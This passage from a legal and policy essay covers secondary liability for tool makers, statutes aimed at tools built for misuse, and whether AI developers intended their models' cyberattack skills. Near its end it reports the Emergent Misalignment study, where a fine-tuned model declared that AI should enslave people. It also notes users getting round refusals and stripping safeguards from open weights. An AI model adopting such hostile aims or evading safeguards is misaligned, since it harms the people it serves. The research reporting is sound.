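Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms. The Court did not say in *Sony* or *Grokster* that these were the only forms. In *Grokster*, it reversed the Ninth Circuit for reading *Sony* too broadly and said that *Sony* did not rule out other kinds of fault-based liability under the common law. Sotomayor would have considered one of these, aiding and abetting, though she concluded that Cox lacked the intent it requires.

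Thomas stopped at two because Congress usually says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, and the Copyright Act does not say so. Sotomayor replied that the Court had settled this more than 40 years earlier, when it held in *Sony* that the Act allows secondary liability by implication. Congress had since passed laws that relied on that holding.

Sotomayor was thinking mainly of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a "safe harbour", a defence against certain copyright claims. To qualify, a provider must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use the defence because a court had already ruled against it for the period in question. In her view, Congress had struck a bargain in which providers take reasonable steps against infringement and in return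 need not fear liability for every infringement they miss.

Sotomayor argued that the majority's rule leaves providers no reason to qualify for the safe harbour, because a provider that faces no liability for serving known infringers gains nothing from a policy of terminating them. The safe harbour does not help with the two remaining forms of liability either, because a provider that promotes infringement, or designs its service for it, is not reasonably carrying out a policy against it. Cox's own lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. The majority's rule would let the shop sell him one without risk of liability.

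Thomas answered that the 1998 Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Under the Act, a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbour also must not count against its argument that its conduct was lawful. Both points are correct, but they don't explain what the safe harbour is now for. The majority's best explanation, which Thomas did not give, is that Congress may have written the defence in case courts extended secondary liability a long way online. As Sotomayor noted, nobody knew in 1998 how far that liability reached. Even so, Congress made protection conditional on acting against repeat infringers, and *Cox* largely removes that condition.

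### Hints, omissions and vague statements

Ten weeks later, a patent case about a fish-oil drug, *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc.* (2026), gave the Supreme Court an opportunity to say what counts as an active step. Regulators had approved Amarin's drug, Vascepa, for treating very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and for reducing cardiovascular risk in certain patients already taking statins. The second use was much more common and was the only one still under patent. Hikma sold a generic version with a "skinny label", which leaves out patented uses.

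State laws allow or require pharmacists to substitute generics for brand-name drugs, so Hikma could expect patients to take its version for both uses. Amarin claimed that Hikma had encouraged the patented use through its label, patient leaflet, website and press releases. The Federal Circuit allowed the case to continue because a doctor could plausibly have read those statements as encouragement to prescribe the drug for that use.

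Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Amarin had to show that Hikma actively encouraged the patented use, regardless of how doctors might have read its statements. Some of the statements had ordinary explanations, such as a legal duty to copy most of Amarin's label or the industry's habit of calling a drug a "generic equivalent". Amarin also complained that the press releases did not mention how limited Hikma's approval was, but Jackson held that an omission is not an active step. The remaining statements, including a warning about side effects for people with heart disease and some sales figures, were too vague.

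Jackson cited *Cox* for the point that knowledge alone is not enough for liability, although in March she had objected to that decision's closed list of grounds for liability. The two positions are compatible because the patent statute requires a person to induce "actively". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the reasoning in *Hikma* applies equally to copyright inducement.

The decision still leaves room for indirect encouragement. Fox Rothschild's *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the Court rejected Hikma's argument that inducement must be express. The firm also reads the decision as focusing on what a company said and did rather than its internal motives. That reading is in some tension with *Grokster*, where StreamCast's private e-mails and draft advertisements were among the most damaging evidence. The two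 decisions are consistent if internal documents can help explain a company's outward acts but cannot substitute for them. On that view, an AI developer whose engineers joked privately about criminals using their model would not be liable for inducement unless the company had also done something to attract or help those criminals.

### A checklist of the evidence

The table applies these copyright and patent decisions to the running example, although other rules would govern a real lawsuit over a computer break-in.

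| Evidence | How it counts | The AI company in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising or demonstrating the unlawful use | Strong evidence of inducement, even if the product has many lawful uses | It advertises the model for chat and coding |
| Courting customers who want the unlawful use | Strong evidence, especially if internal plans confirm it | Nothing suggests that it sought out hackers |
| Helping a customer with an unlawful request | Supports inducement, unlike routine technical support | No employee helped, but the firm could argue that the model's answers were the company's own instructions |
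| Having no filter or other safeguard | Supports other evidence but is not enough alone | It trained the model to refuse and later added a filter |
| Earning more as misuse grows | Supports other evidence but is not enough alone | It charges a flat fee, so an existing subscriber's break-in earns it nothing extra |
| Knowing about misuse and continuing to supply the product | Not enough, even after notices about particular accounts | It kept selling access after confirming the researchers' finding |
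| Deliberately avoiding the facts | Can count as knowledge, but does not show encouragement | It confirmed the finding and did not avoid it |
| Vague statements or missing warnings | Not enough | A failure to publicise the finding would not be inducement |
| Forbidding misuse, warning users or closing accounts | Evidence against inducement, even if enforcement is weak | Its terms of service forbid attacks |

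## How do statutes decide what a tool is primarily for?

Under most design-purpose statutes, a tool's primary purpose depends on its features, its likely uses and how the seller advertises it. Objective purpose, meaning what a reasonable observer would conclude the tool is for, usually counts for more than subjective purpose, meaning what the maker privately wanted. The wording varies, and some laws require proof of both. Nearly all of these laws would not cover a general-purpose AI model, but most would cover a version that someone had fine-tuned for the prohibited use.

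### Breaking digital locks

Copyright owners often lock their works, for example by encrypting a DVD. Since 1998 a US statute, 17 U.S.C. 1201(a)(2), has banned trafficking in tools that get around locks controlling access to a work. A tool is illegal if any one of these is true:

- Someone "primarily designed or produced" it to circumvent the lock.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
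- The seller, or someone working with the seller, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

Because these are alternatives, a tool built mainly to break locks is prohibited even if it is advertised carefully. The second limb is also stricter for makers than *Sony*, because it requires the lawful uses to have real commercial significance. *Sony* protects a product that is merely capable of substantial lawful use.

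*321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios* (2004) applied the rule to a product with several functions. 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs, including encrypted ones. It argued that customers wanted lawful backup copies and that only a small part of the program dealt with encryption. Judge Susan Illston, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled for the film studios because the ban extends to any "component, or part thereof", and one part of the program did nothing except defeat the encryption. What customers later did with their copies made no difference. Congress had thus settled the question that divided the judges in *Ricoh*, whether to judge the whole product or the offending part. 321 Studios could comply by removing the offending part, and soon released a version without it.

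*Yout v. RIAA* is about what counts as a lock. Yout runs a website that lets people save audio and video from YouTube as files. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) told Google that the site circumvented YouTube's protections, and in 2020 Yout sued for a declaration that it had done nothing unlawful. It argued that YouTube has no real lock, because anyone can get the same files by following a few steps in an ordinary web browser. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the case in 2022, and the Second Circuit heard Yout's appeal in early 2024. If courts define circumvention broadly, many more tools will have it as their main function, and the word "primarily" will give toolmakers little protection.

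### Bugging devices

The federal ban on wiretapping equipment, 18 U.S.C. 2512, covers making, possessing or selling a device if the person knows or has reason to know that its design "renders it primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. A 1968 Senate report on the law gave examples such as a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and microphones hidden in cuff links and wristwatches. The report added that innocent uses would not exempt a device.

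A test of what a device is "primarily useful" for, unlike a test of what it is "primarily designed" for, can cover an ability that the maker did not intend, but only if that ability accounts for most of the device's usefulness. Suppose an inventor builds a tiny transmitter for birdwatchers, and it turns out to be good for little except eavesdropping. If she has reason to know that, she can commit the offence by continuing to sell it, even though she never meant it for eavesdropping.

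The statute separately bans advertising any device, even an ordinary one, for use in secret interception. Prosecutors used both parts of the law against Hammad Akbar, who sold StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone. They alleged he had planned to sell it mainly to people who suspected their partners of cheating. Akbar pleaded guilty in 2014 and was fined $500,000, so no court had to decide how the ban applies to software with a plausible lawful use, such as monitoring a child's phone.

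### Drug paraphernalia

The US Supreme Court addressed the difference between subjective and objective purpose most directly in *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994). The defendants ran a shop in Iowa that sold pipes, scales and substances for diluting drugs, and advertised "coke kits" in the magazine *High Times*. Federal law defined drug paraphernalia as equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and the Court had to decide whose intention that meant.

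Justice Harry Blackmun, who had written the dissent in *Sony*, held that "primarily intended" referred to an item's likely use, not to any particular person's intent. The statute listed items such as bongs as examples of paraphernalia. It also directed courts to evidence that anyone could examine, including instructions, advertising, how a shop displayed the goods, and the goods' legitimate uses in the community. Blackmun gave no weight to contrived uses, such as keeping flowers in a bong.

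Although the tool was defined objectively, the prosecution still had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs. It did not have to prove that the seller wanted this, or knew what any particular customer would do. If *Cox* had applied the same rule to copyright, such knowledge would have been enough for liability once a court had found that the service was mainly for infringement. Internet providers would still not have been liable, because most people use their connections lawfully.

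### Hacking tools

Security professionals use many of the same programs as criminals. A tester a bank hires to break into its network may use the same password cracker and attack code as a thief. Lawmakers who ban hacking tools therefore have to avoid banning the testers' software.

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires parties to criminalise making or distributing a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. The maker or distributor must also intend that someone use the device for such an offence. Article 6(2) rules out liability where they have no criminal purpose, as in authorised testing.

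The Convention's explanatory report describes this as a compromise. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that. They also considered covering every tool and relying on the defendant's intent alone, but rejected that as too broad. Under the wording they chose, a program must first be objectively a hacking tool, and they expected this requirement to exclude most dual-use programs before intent becomes relevant.

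Germany's version worried its security industry because it referred simply to programs whose purpose is to commit an offence. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from the head of a security company, a lecturer and a Linux user, finding that the law did not threaten their work. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with criminal use in mind, not merely because it is suitable for crime. The criminal aim must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing.

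Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, has no primary-purpose test. It covers any "article", including a program or data. A person commits an offence by making or supplying an article with the intention that someone use it to commit a computer crime, or by supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used to commit" such a crime. The lawful uses of a dual-use tool therefore don't by themselves protect its supplier, whose liability depends on what they intended or believed.

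This offence might apply to the company in the running example if it operated in England. Once the company has confirmed the researchers' finding, its managers probably believe that someone will use the model for a break-in. That belief fits the wording of the offence if the "article" is the model as a whole, but not if a court looks at each supply separately, because any given subscriber is very unlikely to be a hacker. The second reading is more sensible, since the first would criminalise anyone who distributes a popular security tool. Giving customers access to a hosted model also may not count as supplying an article.

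The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, has issued guidance meant to reduce the risk. It tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users. It also tells them to consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use the tool, for instance whether the supplier circulated it to vetted security professionals or posted it openly. Access controls can therefore affect the decision to prosecute, though the statute does not mention them.

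The table applies the wording of each law to a general-purpose model and to a copy fine-tuned for the forbidden use. No court has decided these points.

| Law | What decides the case | General-purpose model | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 U.S.C. 1201(a)(2) | Design, commercial uses or marketing | Outside, unless the seller markets it for breaking locks or a court treats one ability as a "part" | Probably covered, by design or marketing |
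| 18 U.S.C. 2512 | What the design makes the device mainly useful for | Outside, because other uses dominate | Doubtful, because the spyware the model writes does the intercepting |
| Drug paraphernalia law | Likely use, plus the seller's knowledge | Would be outside a similar law on software | Would be covered by a similar law on software |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Objective primary design, plus criminal intent | Outside | Covered if the person who fine-tuned it intends criminal use |
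| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | The supplier's intention or belief | Arguable once the supplier believes criminal use is likely | Covered if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely |

### Child abuse images and the UK's 2026 Act

Parliament wrote two offences with AI image tools in mind, and neither definition contains the word "primarily". Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in August the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

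The offence fills a gap in earlier law, which banned child sexual abuse images but not the models fine-tuned to make them. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material (2026), offenders were training ready-made models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sold the results to other offenders. One anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

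People who possess or supply such a model have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Someone who received one without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for criminal investigations, the security services and the regulator Ofcom. An internet company that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A model-sharing website would therefore have to act on a credible report about a particular file.

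Makers and adapters have no equivalent defence of ignorance, so their liability depends heavily on the words "for use for". Section 72 does not specify whether these refer to the maker's aim or to what a reasonable person would think. English courts generally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded it, which favours the maker's aim. Either way, a company that trains an image model for illustrators has not made it for creating abuse images, even if it later learns that the model can produce them. The factsheet states that "This offence will not criminalise AI developers", but the statute contains no such exemption, so a developer who built a model to create abuse images would still be guilty.

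Several members of the House of Lords thought this left out the more common tools. In a debate on 2 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that the Bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that users can manipulate into producing the same images. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had earlier proposed a broader offence, said the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively created" to produce abuse images.

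"Exclusively" is stricter than the wording of section 72. A fine-tuned model normally keeps most of the abilities of the model it came from, so it can still draw a landscape. If section 72 applied only to tools with no other use, it would not cover the models the government wanted to ban. But Kidron was right that the offence does not cover a mainstream model that people misuse.

Her remedy, Amendment 209, would have required online services to assess and address the risk that people would use them to create or share such material. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that it duplicated the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty. He pointed to a separate government amendment extending that Act to more AI services, and to a new defence that lets authorised people test models for these abilities. Kidron answered that officials had told her the government amendment covered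 only chatbots. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, supported risk assessment in principle but asked what standard companies would have to meet. The House rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the final Act lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services, but the Act does not itself impose those duties.

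### Tools for making fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, is aimed at "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Unlike section 72, it does not cover possession. The maximum sentence is three years.

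Here Parliament did settle whose view of the purpose counts. The test is whether a reasonable person would think, "having regard to all the circumstances", that the defendant made or supplied the tool for the forbidden use. An app developer who sincerely believes his product is a fashion tool can be guilty if its features, advertising and customers would persuade a reasonable person that he made it for the forbidden use.

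The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* memorandum (2026), on the Bill's compatibility with human rights, calls making or supplying a tool for generating fake nudes a strict-liability offence. According to the memorandum, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would consider it to be for generating such images, so a tool is not illegal merely because it can produce them.

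The defendant can then escape liability by proving that they "took all reasonable steps to prevent the thing being used" to make such images without the consent of the person shown. The burden is on the defendant because the government thinks makers know best what precautions they took. The defence makes most sense for a tool that produces intimate images of people who have agreed to it, since the offence covers those tools too. Hanson and Levitt (2026) confirmed in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence would capture "all intimate image generators", including AI models, whether or not the people in the images had consented.

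That phrase applies only to a model that is already an intimate image generator, although it sounds broad enough to cover any capable image model. A mainstream model that refuses to undress people would almost certainly fall outside the offence, even if a few users get round the refusals. The offence would cover a version that someone fine-tunes on nude photographs and offers for use on pictures of classmates.

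A mainstream model that readily produces these images is the hard case. Hanson told the Lords that people had recently used the Grok chatbot to create and share non-consensual intimate deepfakes. If a company knows that this is happening on a large scale and keeps supplying the same feature, the phrase "all the circumstances" is wide enough to include those facts, and each new supply could be judged on what was known at the time. A defendant could answer that a product with thousands of other uses is still not "for use as" a generator of intimate images, even if some customers use it that way. The offence covers a "thing" without mentioning its parts, so to single out the image-editing feature, a prosecutor would have to argue that the feature is itself a program or service.

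If the prosecutor succeeded, the case would depend on the company's safeguards. In *Grokster*, a missing filter could only support other evidence of unlawful intent. Under section 99, a company that left out a reasonable filter would lose its defence, and a filter that stopped most requests would not be enough if the company could reasonably have done more. A developer that releases open weights would find this defence especially hard to establish, because users can remove many safeguards after downloading the model. It would have to show that it took every precaution that could reasonably be expected before release, and a court might decide that withholding the weights was one of those precautions.

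## In what sense are a model's harmful capabilities unintended?

A model's harmful capabilities are unintended mostly in the sense that nobody trained the model to have them. A developer that calls a capability "unintended" may mean that it did not aim at the capability, did not predict it, did not know of it at release, or knew of it and did not want it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. The evidence is best for computer-attack skills, where it gives reasonable support to the claim that a developer can produce such skills without aiming at them. Support is much weaker for the claim that nobody could have foreseen them, and in the best-known case the developer knew of them before release.

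| Claim | When it matters | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Not aimed at | When the developer chooses training data and rewards | Training data, reward rules and internal plans |
| Not predicted | Before training ends | Internal forecasts and results from earlier or smaller models |
| Not known at release | On the day of launch | Test results, and records of tests the developer decided not to run |
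| Known and unwanted | From discovery onwards | Safeguards, limits on access, and whether the developer offers the ability to anyone |

The company in the running example did not intend its model to be able to attack computers and did not know at launch that it could. After the researchers discovered the ability, the company can say only that it knew of it and tried to contain it. Whether the company should have predicted the ability depends on how predictable such abilities are, which researchers have debated since 2022.

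### Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays close to random guessing until scale (computing power, number of weights or amount of training data) reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance. Developers often forecast a larger model's performance by extending the trend from smaller ones, but Wei and colleagues pointed out that this would not have directly predicted an emergent ability.

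Wei et al.'s definition of emergence compares models of different sizes and doesn't consider what the developer wanted. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that these abilities appear suddenly "whether the models are explicitly trained on them or not". A company could train its models to do arithmetic and see no result until it built a large enough one. The ability would then be emergent in Wei's sense even though the company intended it. Company reports now tend to use "emerged" for abilities that nobody trained for, so readers can easily mistake a claim about scale for one about what the developer intended.

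Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument. Many tests use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer. When researchers use a measure that registers partial progress, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, the jump becomes a smooth curve.

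Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake spoils the result, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A tester who sets 100 such tasks will most likely see no successes from the model at 50%, and quite possibly none from the model at 60%. The model at 90% will complete about 35, and the model at 99% about 90. The successes appear suddenly even though accuracy on each step rose steadily.

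An average can also mask steady changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns at first cancelled out, keeping the overall score flat until performance on easy questions began its second rise, when the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where this sharp rise would begin and how well models would perform beyond that point.

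Both arguments weaken the excuse that an ability appeared without warning, because a developer that had tracked the right intermediate measure could have extrapolated the trend. But the developer has to choose that measure in advance, and small errors in forecasting it compound. In the ten-step task, a forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per step when the true figure is 95% will predict a 35% success rate when the actual rate is 60%. Schaeffer's argument also doesn't make the danger any less sudden for victims, since they lose nothing in a break-in that fails at the ninth step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still concluded that such abilities are difficult to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models.

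### Did Anthropic aim at Mythos Preview's attack skills?

The debate over graphs took on practical importance in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own security researchers found the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

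Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla, its maker, then repaired. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write exploits for those flaws in the unrepaired version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as powerful, so tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, are a useful check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human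 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI warned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

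AISI's results establish that the model had the ability, but they cannot show where it came from. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is plausible, because someone who understands a flaw well enough to repair it knows a good deal about how to exploit it. The researchers also observed that the same improvements had made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

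A rival explanation is that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos Preview to attack software, though this is a guess, because outsiders cannot see the training process. Attacks on software are almost ideal for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. A computer can easily check whether an attack worked, and the internet is full of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had most of what it needed, because it trained its models heavily on coding and regularly tested them for attack skills as a safety measure. It could have turned those tests into training exercises with little extra work. The results also fit this explanation, because Mythos Preview improved enormously at attacks, substantially at coding and less in most other areas, and a sharp rise in one skill is often a sign that a developer trained for it.

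If this guess were right, Anthropic's account would be wrong or at best carefully worded. The word "explicitly" would still allow for coding exercises that happened to reward finding flaws, for example. But no direct evidence supports the guess, and a later model offers a better test of the general idea.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a document the developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken the same approach with the model it replaced, Opus 4.8. If so, deliberate cybersecurity training can't explain the difference between the two. The table gives Anthropic's own results with safeguards switched off, and includes its stronger Mythos 5 model for comparison.

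| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Realistic multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

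Attack skill rose several-fold on some of these tests without deliberate attack training, which is good evidence that general training can produce it. Anthropic wrote that the skill "likely" came from general improvement. But the training data for Opus 5 also included text generated by other models, some of which may have been good at attacks, so part of the skill may have come from that text.

The same table also gives the sceptics some support. It shows that Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but stayed well behind at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. If so, such training makes a difference, which raises the question of whether the Mythos models had any, although they may be better at exploits simply because they are more capable. The claim that Anthropic did not aim at attack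 skills is therefore credible for Opus 5, and plausible but unproven for Mythos Preview. A court could investigate further than outside observers can by ordering Anthropic to produce its training records.

### How well can developers forecast these skills?

A developer can leave a skill out of its training plans and still expect the model to acquire it. Anthropic evidently expected this by July 2026, because it launched Opus 5 with filters for attack requests. It is less clear whether Anthropic expected it before Mythos Preview. In March, its researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later they described Mythos Preview as doing both.

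The best outside evidence on timing is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of skill at building exploits, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Extending that line would have predicted a model as skilled as Mythos Preview in roughly November 2026. Mythos Preview arrived in April, about seven months early, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

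So the ability came early, but not without warning. In AISI's tests, models had gone from barely completing beginner-level tasks to solving expert-level ones in two years. An index that averages fifteen tests is also easier to forecast than a single ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Deep Ganguli and colleagues: general performance is predictable, while performance on a specific task can emerge abruptly. Anthropic could not have used Epoch AI's trend line to predict when a model would start writing working Firefox exploits.

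Anthropic has tended to publicly underestimate how fast model capabilities would grow. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. For models before Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 1.1 months. The researchers had said they expected the doubling to level off eventually, but it sped up to every 0.7 months.

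In the same May post, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 5 to the general public with its attack-related filters switched on. AISI had tested early versions and found they performed about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attacks, finishing the 32-step network in 8 of 10 attempts.

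By the middle of 2026, a developer training a strong coding model had good reason to expect it to become skilled at cyberattacks, whatever the training rewarded. The developer could not have predicted to within half a year when that skill would become dangerous, or against which targets. The company in the running example would therefore find it hard to argue that the ability was unforeseeable, and easier to argue that nobody could have specified it in advance.

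### Known before release, and wanted by some

Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's attack skills at release and withheld the model from general sale because of them. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic warned in the announcement that the consequences could be severe if such abilities reached people who would not use them safely.

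Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and in September it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair, the Fable version is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The newest pair came out on 9 November, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

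"Known and unwanted" is a poor description of attack skills in general-purpose models. Anthropic wants security teams to be able to use them. Since October it has offered qualifying professionals three tiers of access, each of which blocks fewer requests than the public version. Opus 5 lets any customer look for flaws in source code, which programmers need to do with their own work, but blocks the same search in finished programs, where attackers more often do it. The company does not want certain people to use these skills in certain ways. It would be odd to call the skills themselves unintended, just as it would be odd to say that a lockmaker who teaches locksmiths to open locks did not intend them to learn.

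Some harmful abilities are more clearly unintended. No ordinary customer needs a model that can produce sexual images of children, and a developer that discovers this ability will want to remove it. A developer can try to remove an ability that nobody should have, but if security teams pay for an ability, the developer can only control who uses it and how.

### What tests before release miss

What a developer knows at launch depends on what it tested, and even well-funded developers have had trouble measuring these skills. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure the model's skill. The company therefore had to rely on having the model hunt for real flaws, which showed that the skill was considerable but did not quantify it. Two harder tests became available over the following month.

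Testers also sometimes examine a different version of a model from the one customers get. Epoch AI found that some early evaluations of Mythos Preview had used a weaker, unfinished version that was close to GPT-5.5, which caused much confusion over whether the model was special. AISI at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but later found that the version Anthropic had supplied to its partners in April completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

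Test results also depend on how much effort the testers put in. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (pieces of text, roughly a word or less each), and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. Prompts matter a little. In the Chrome test, Opus 5's average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 when the testing software told it to keep going each time it stopped early. Surrounding software can matter more. On the public scoreboard for that test in May, only one model other than Mythos Preview had produced any complete exploits, for 2 of 41 flaws, and only with the help of a proprietary system built around it. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what a model can do, except where the test environment is easier than the real world, as AISI's undefended network was.

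A skill can also go unnoticed because nobody has paid to look for it. After Project Glasswing began, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautioned that the rise might reflect funding as much as ability, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had run several AI tools over their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may therefore have been better at finding flaws than anyone realised at their release.

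A developer can take months to review its own records. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in a security incident during testing in January, because its first search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access.

Tests for help with biological weapons are harder still, because the result depends on what people do with the model's answers. For the November models, Anthropic had teams work on demanding scientific problems with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results at length. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier one, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Yet no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model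 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, but he doubted that this method would give warning before a model does. His worry seems justified, because the time saved nearly doubled between models while feasibility stayed low, and nobody knows how much more time a model can save before feasibility rises too.

These gaps matter when a developer claims it did not know of an ability at release. The claim can be honest, but the developer's lack of knowledge may still result from its decisions about which tests to run, how long to run them and which version of the model to test.

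### When fine-tuning changes more than the developer meant

Besides giving a model unintended skills, training can change what the model tends to do, sometimes in ways that have no obvious connection with the training material.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code containing security flaws, with no warning about them. Afterwards the model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance by declaring that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, and the wider effect did not appear, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause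 it. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant.

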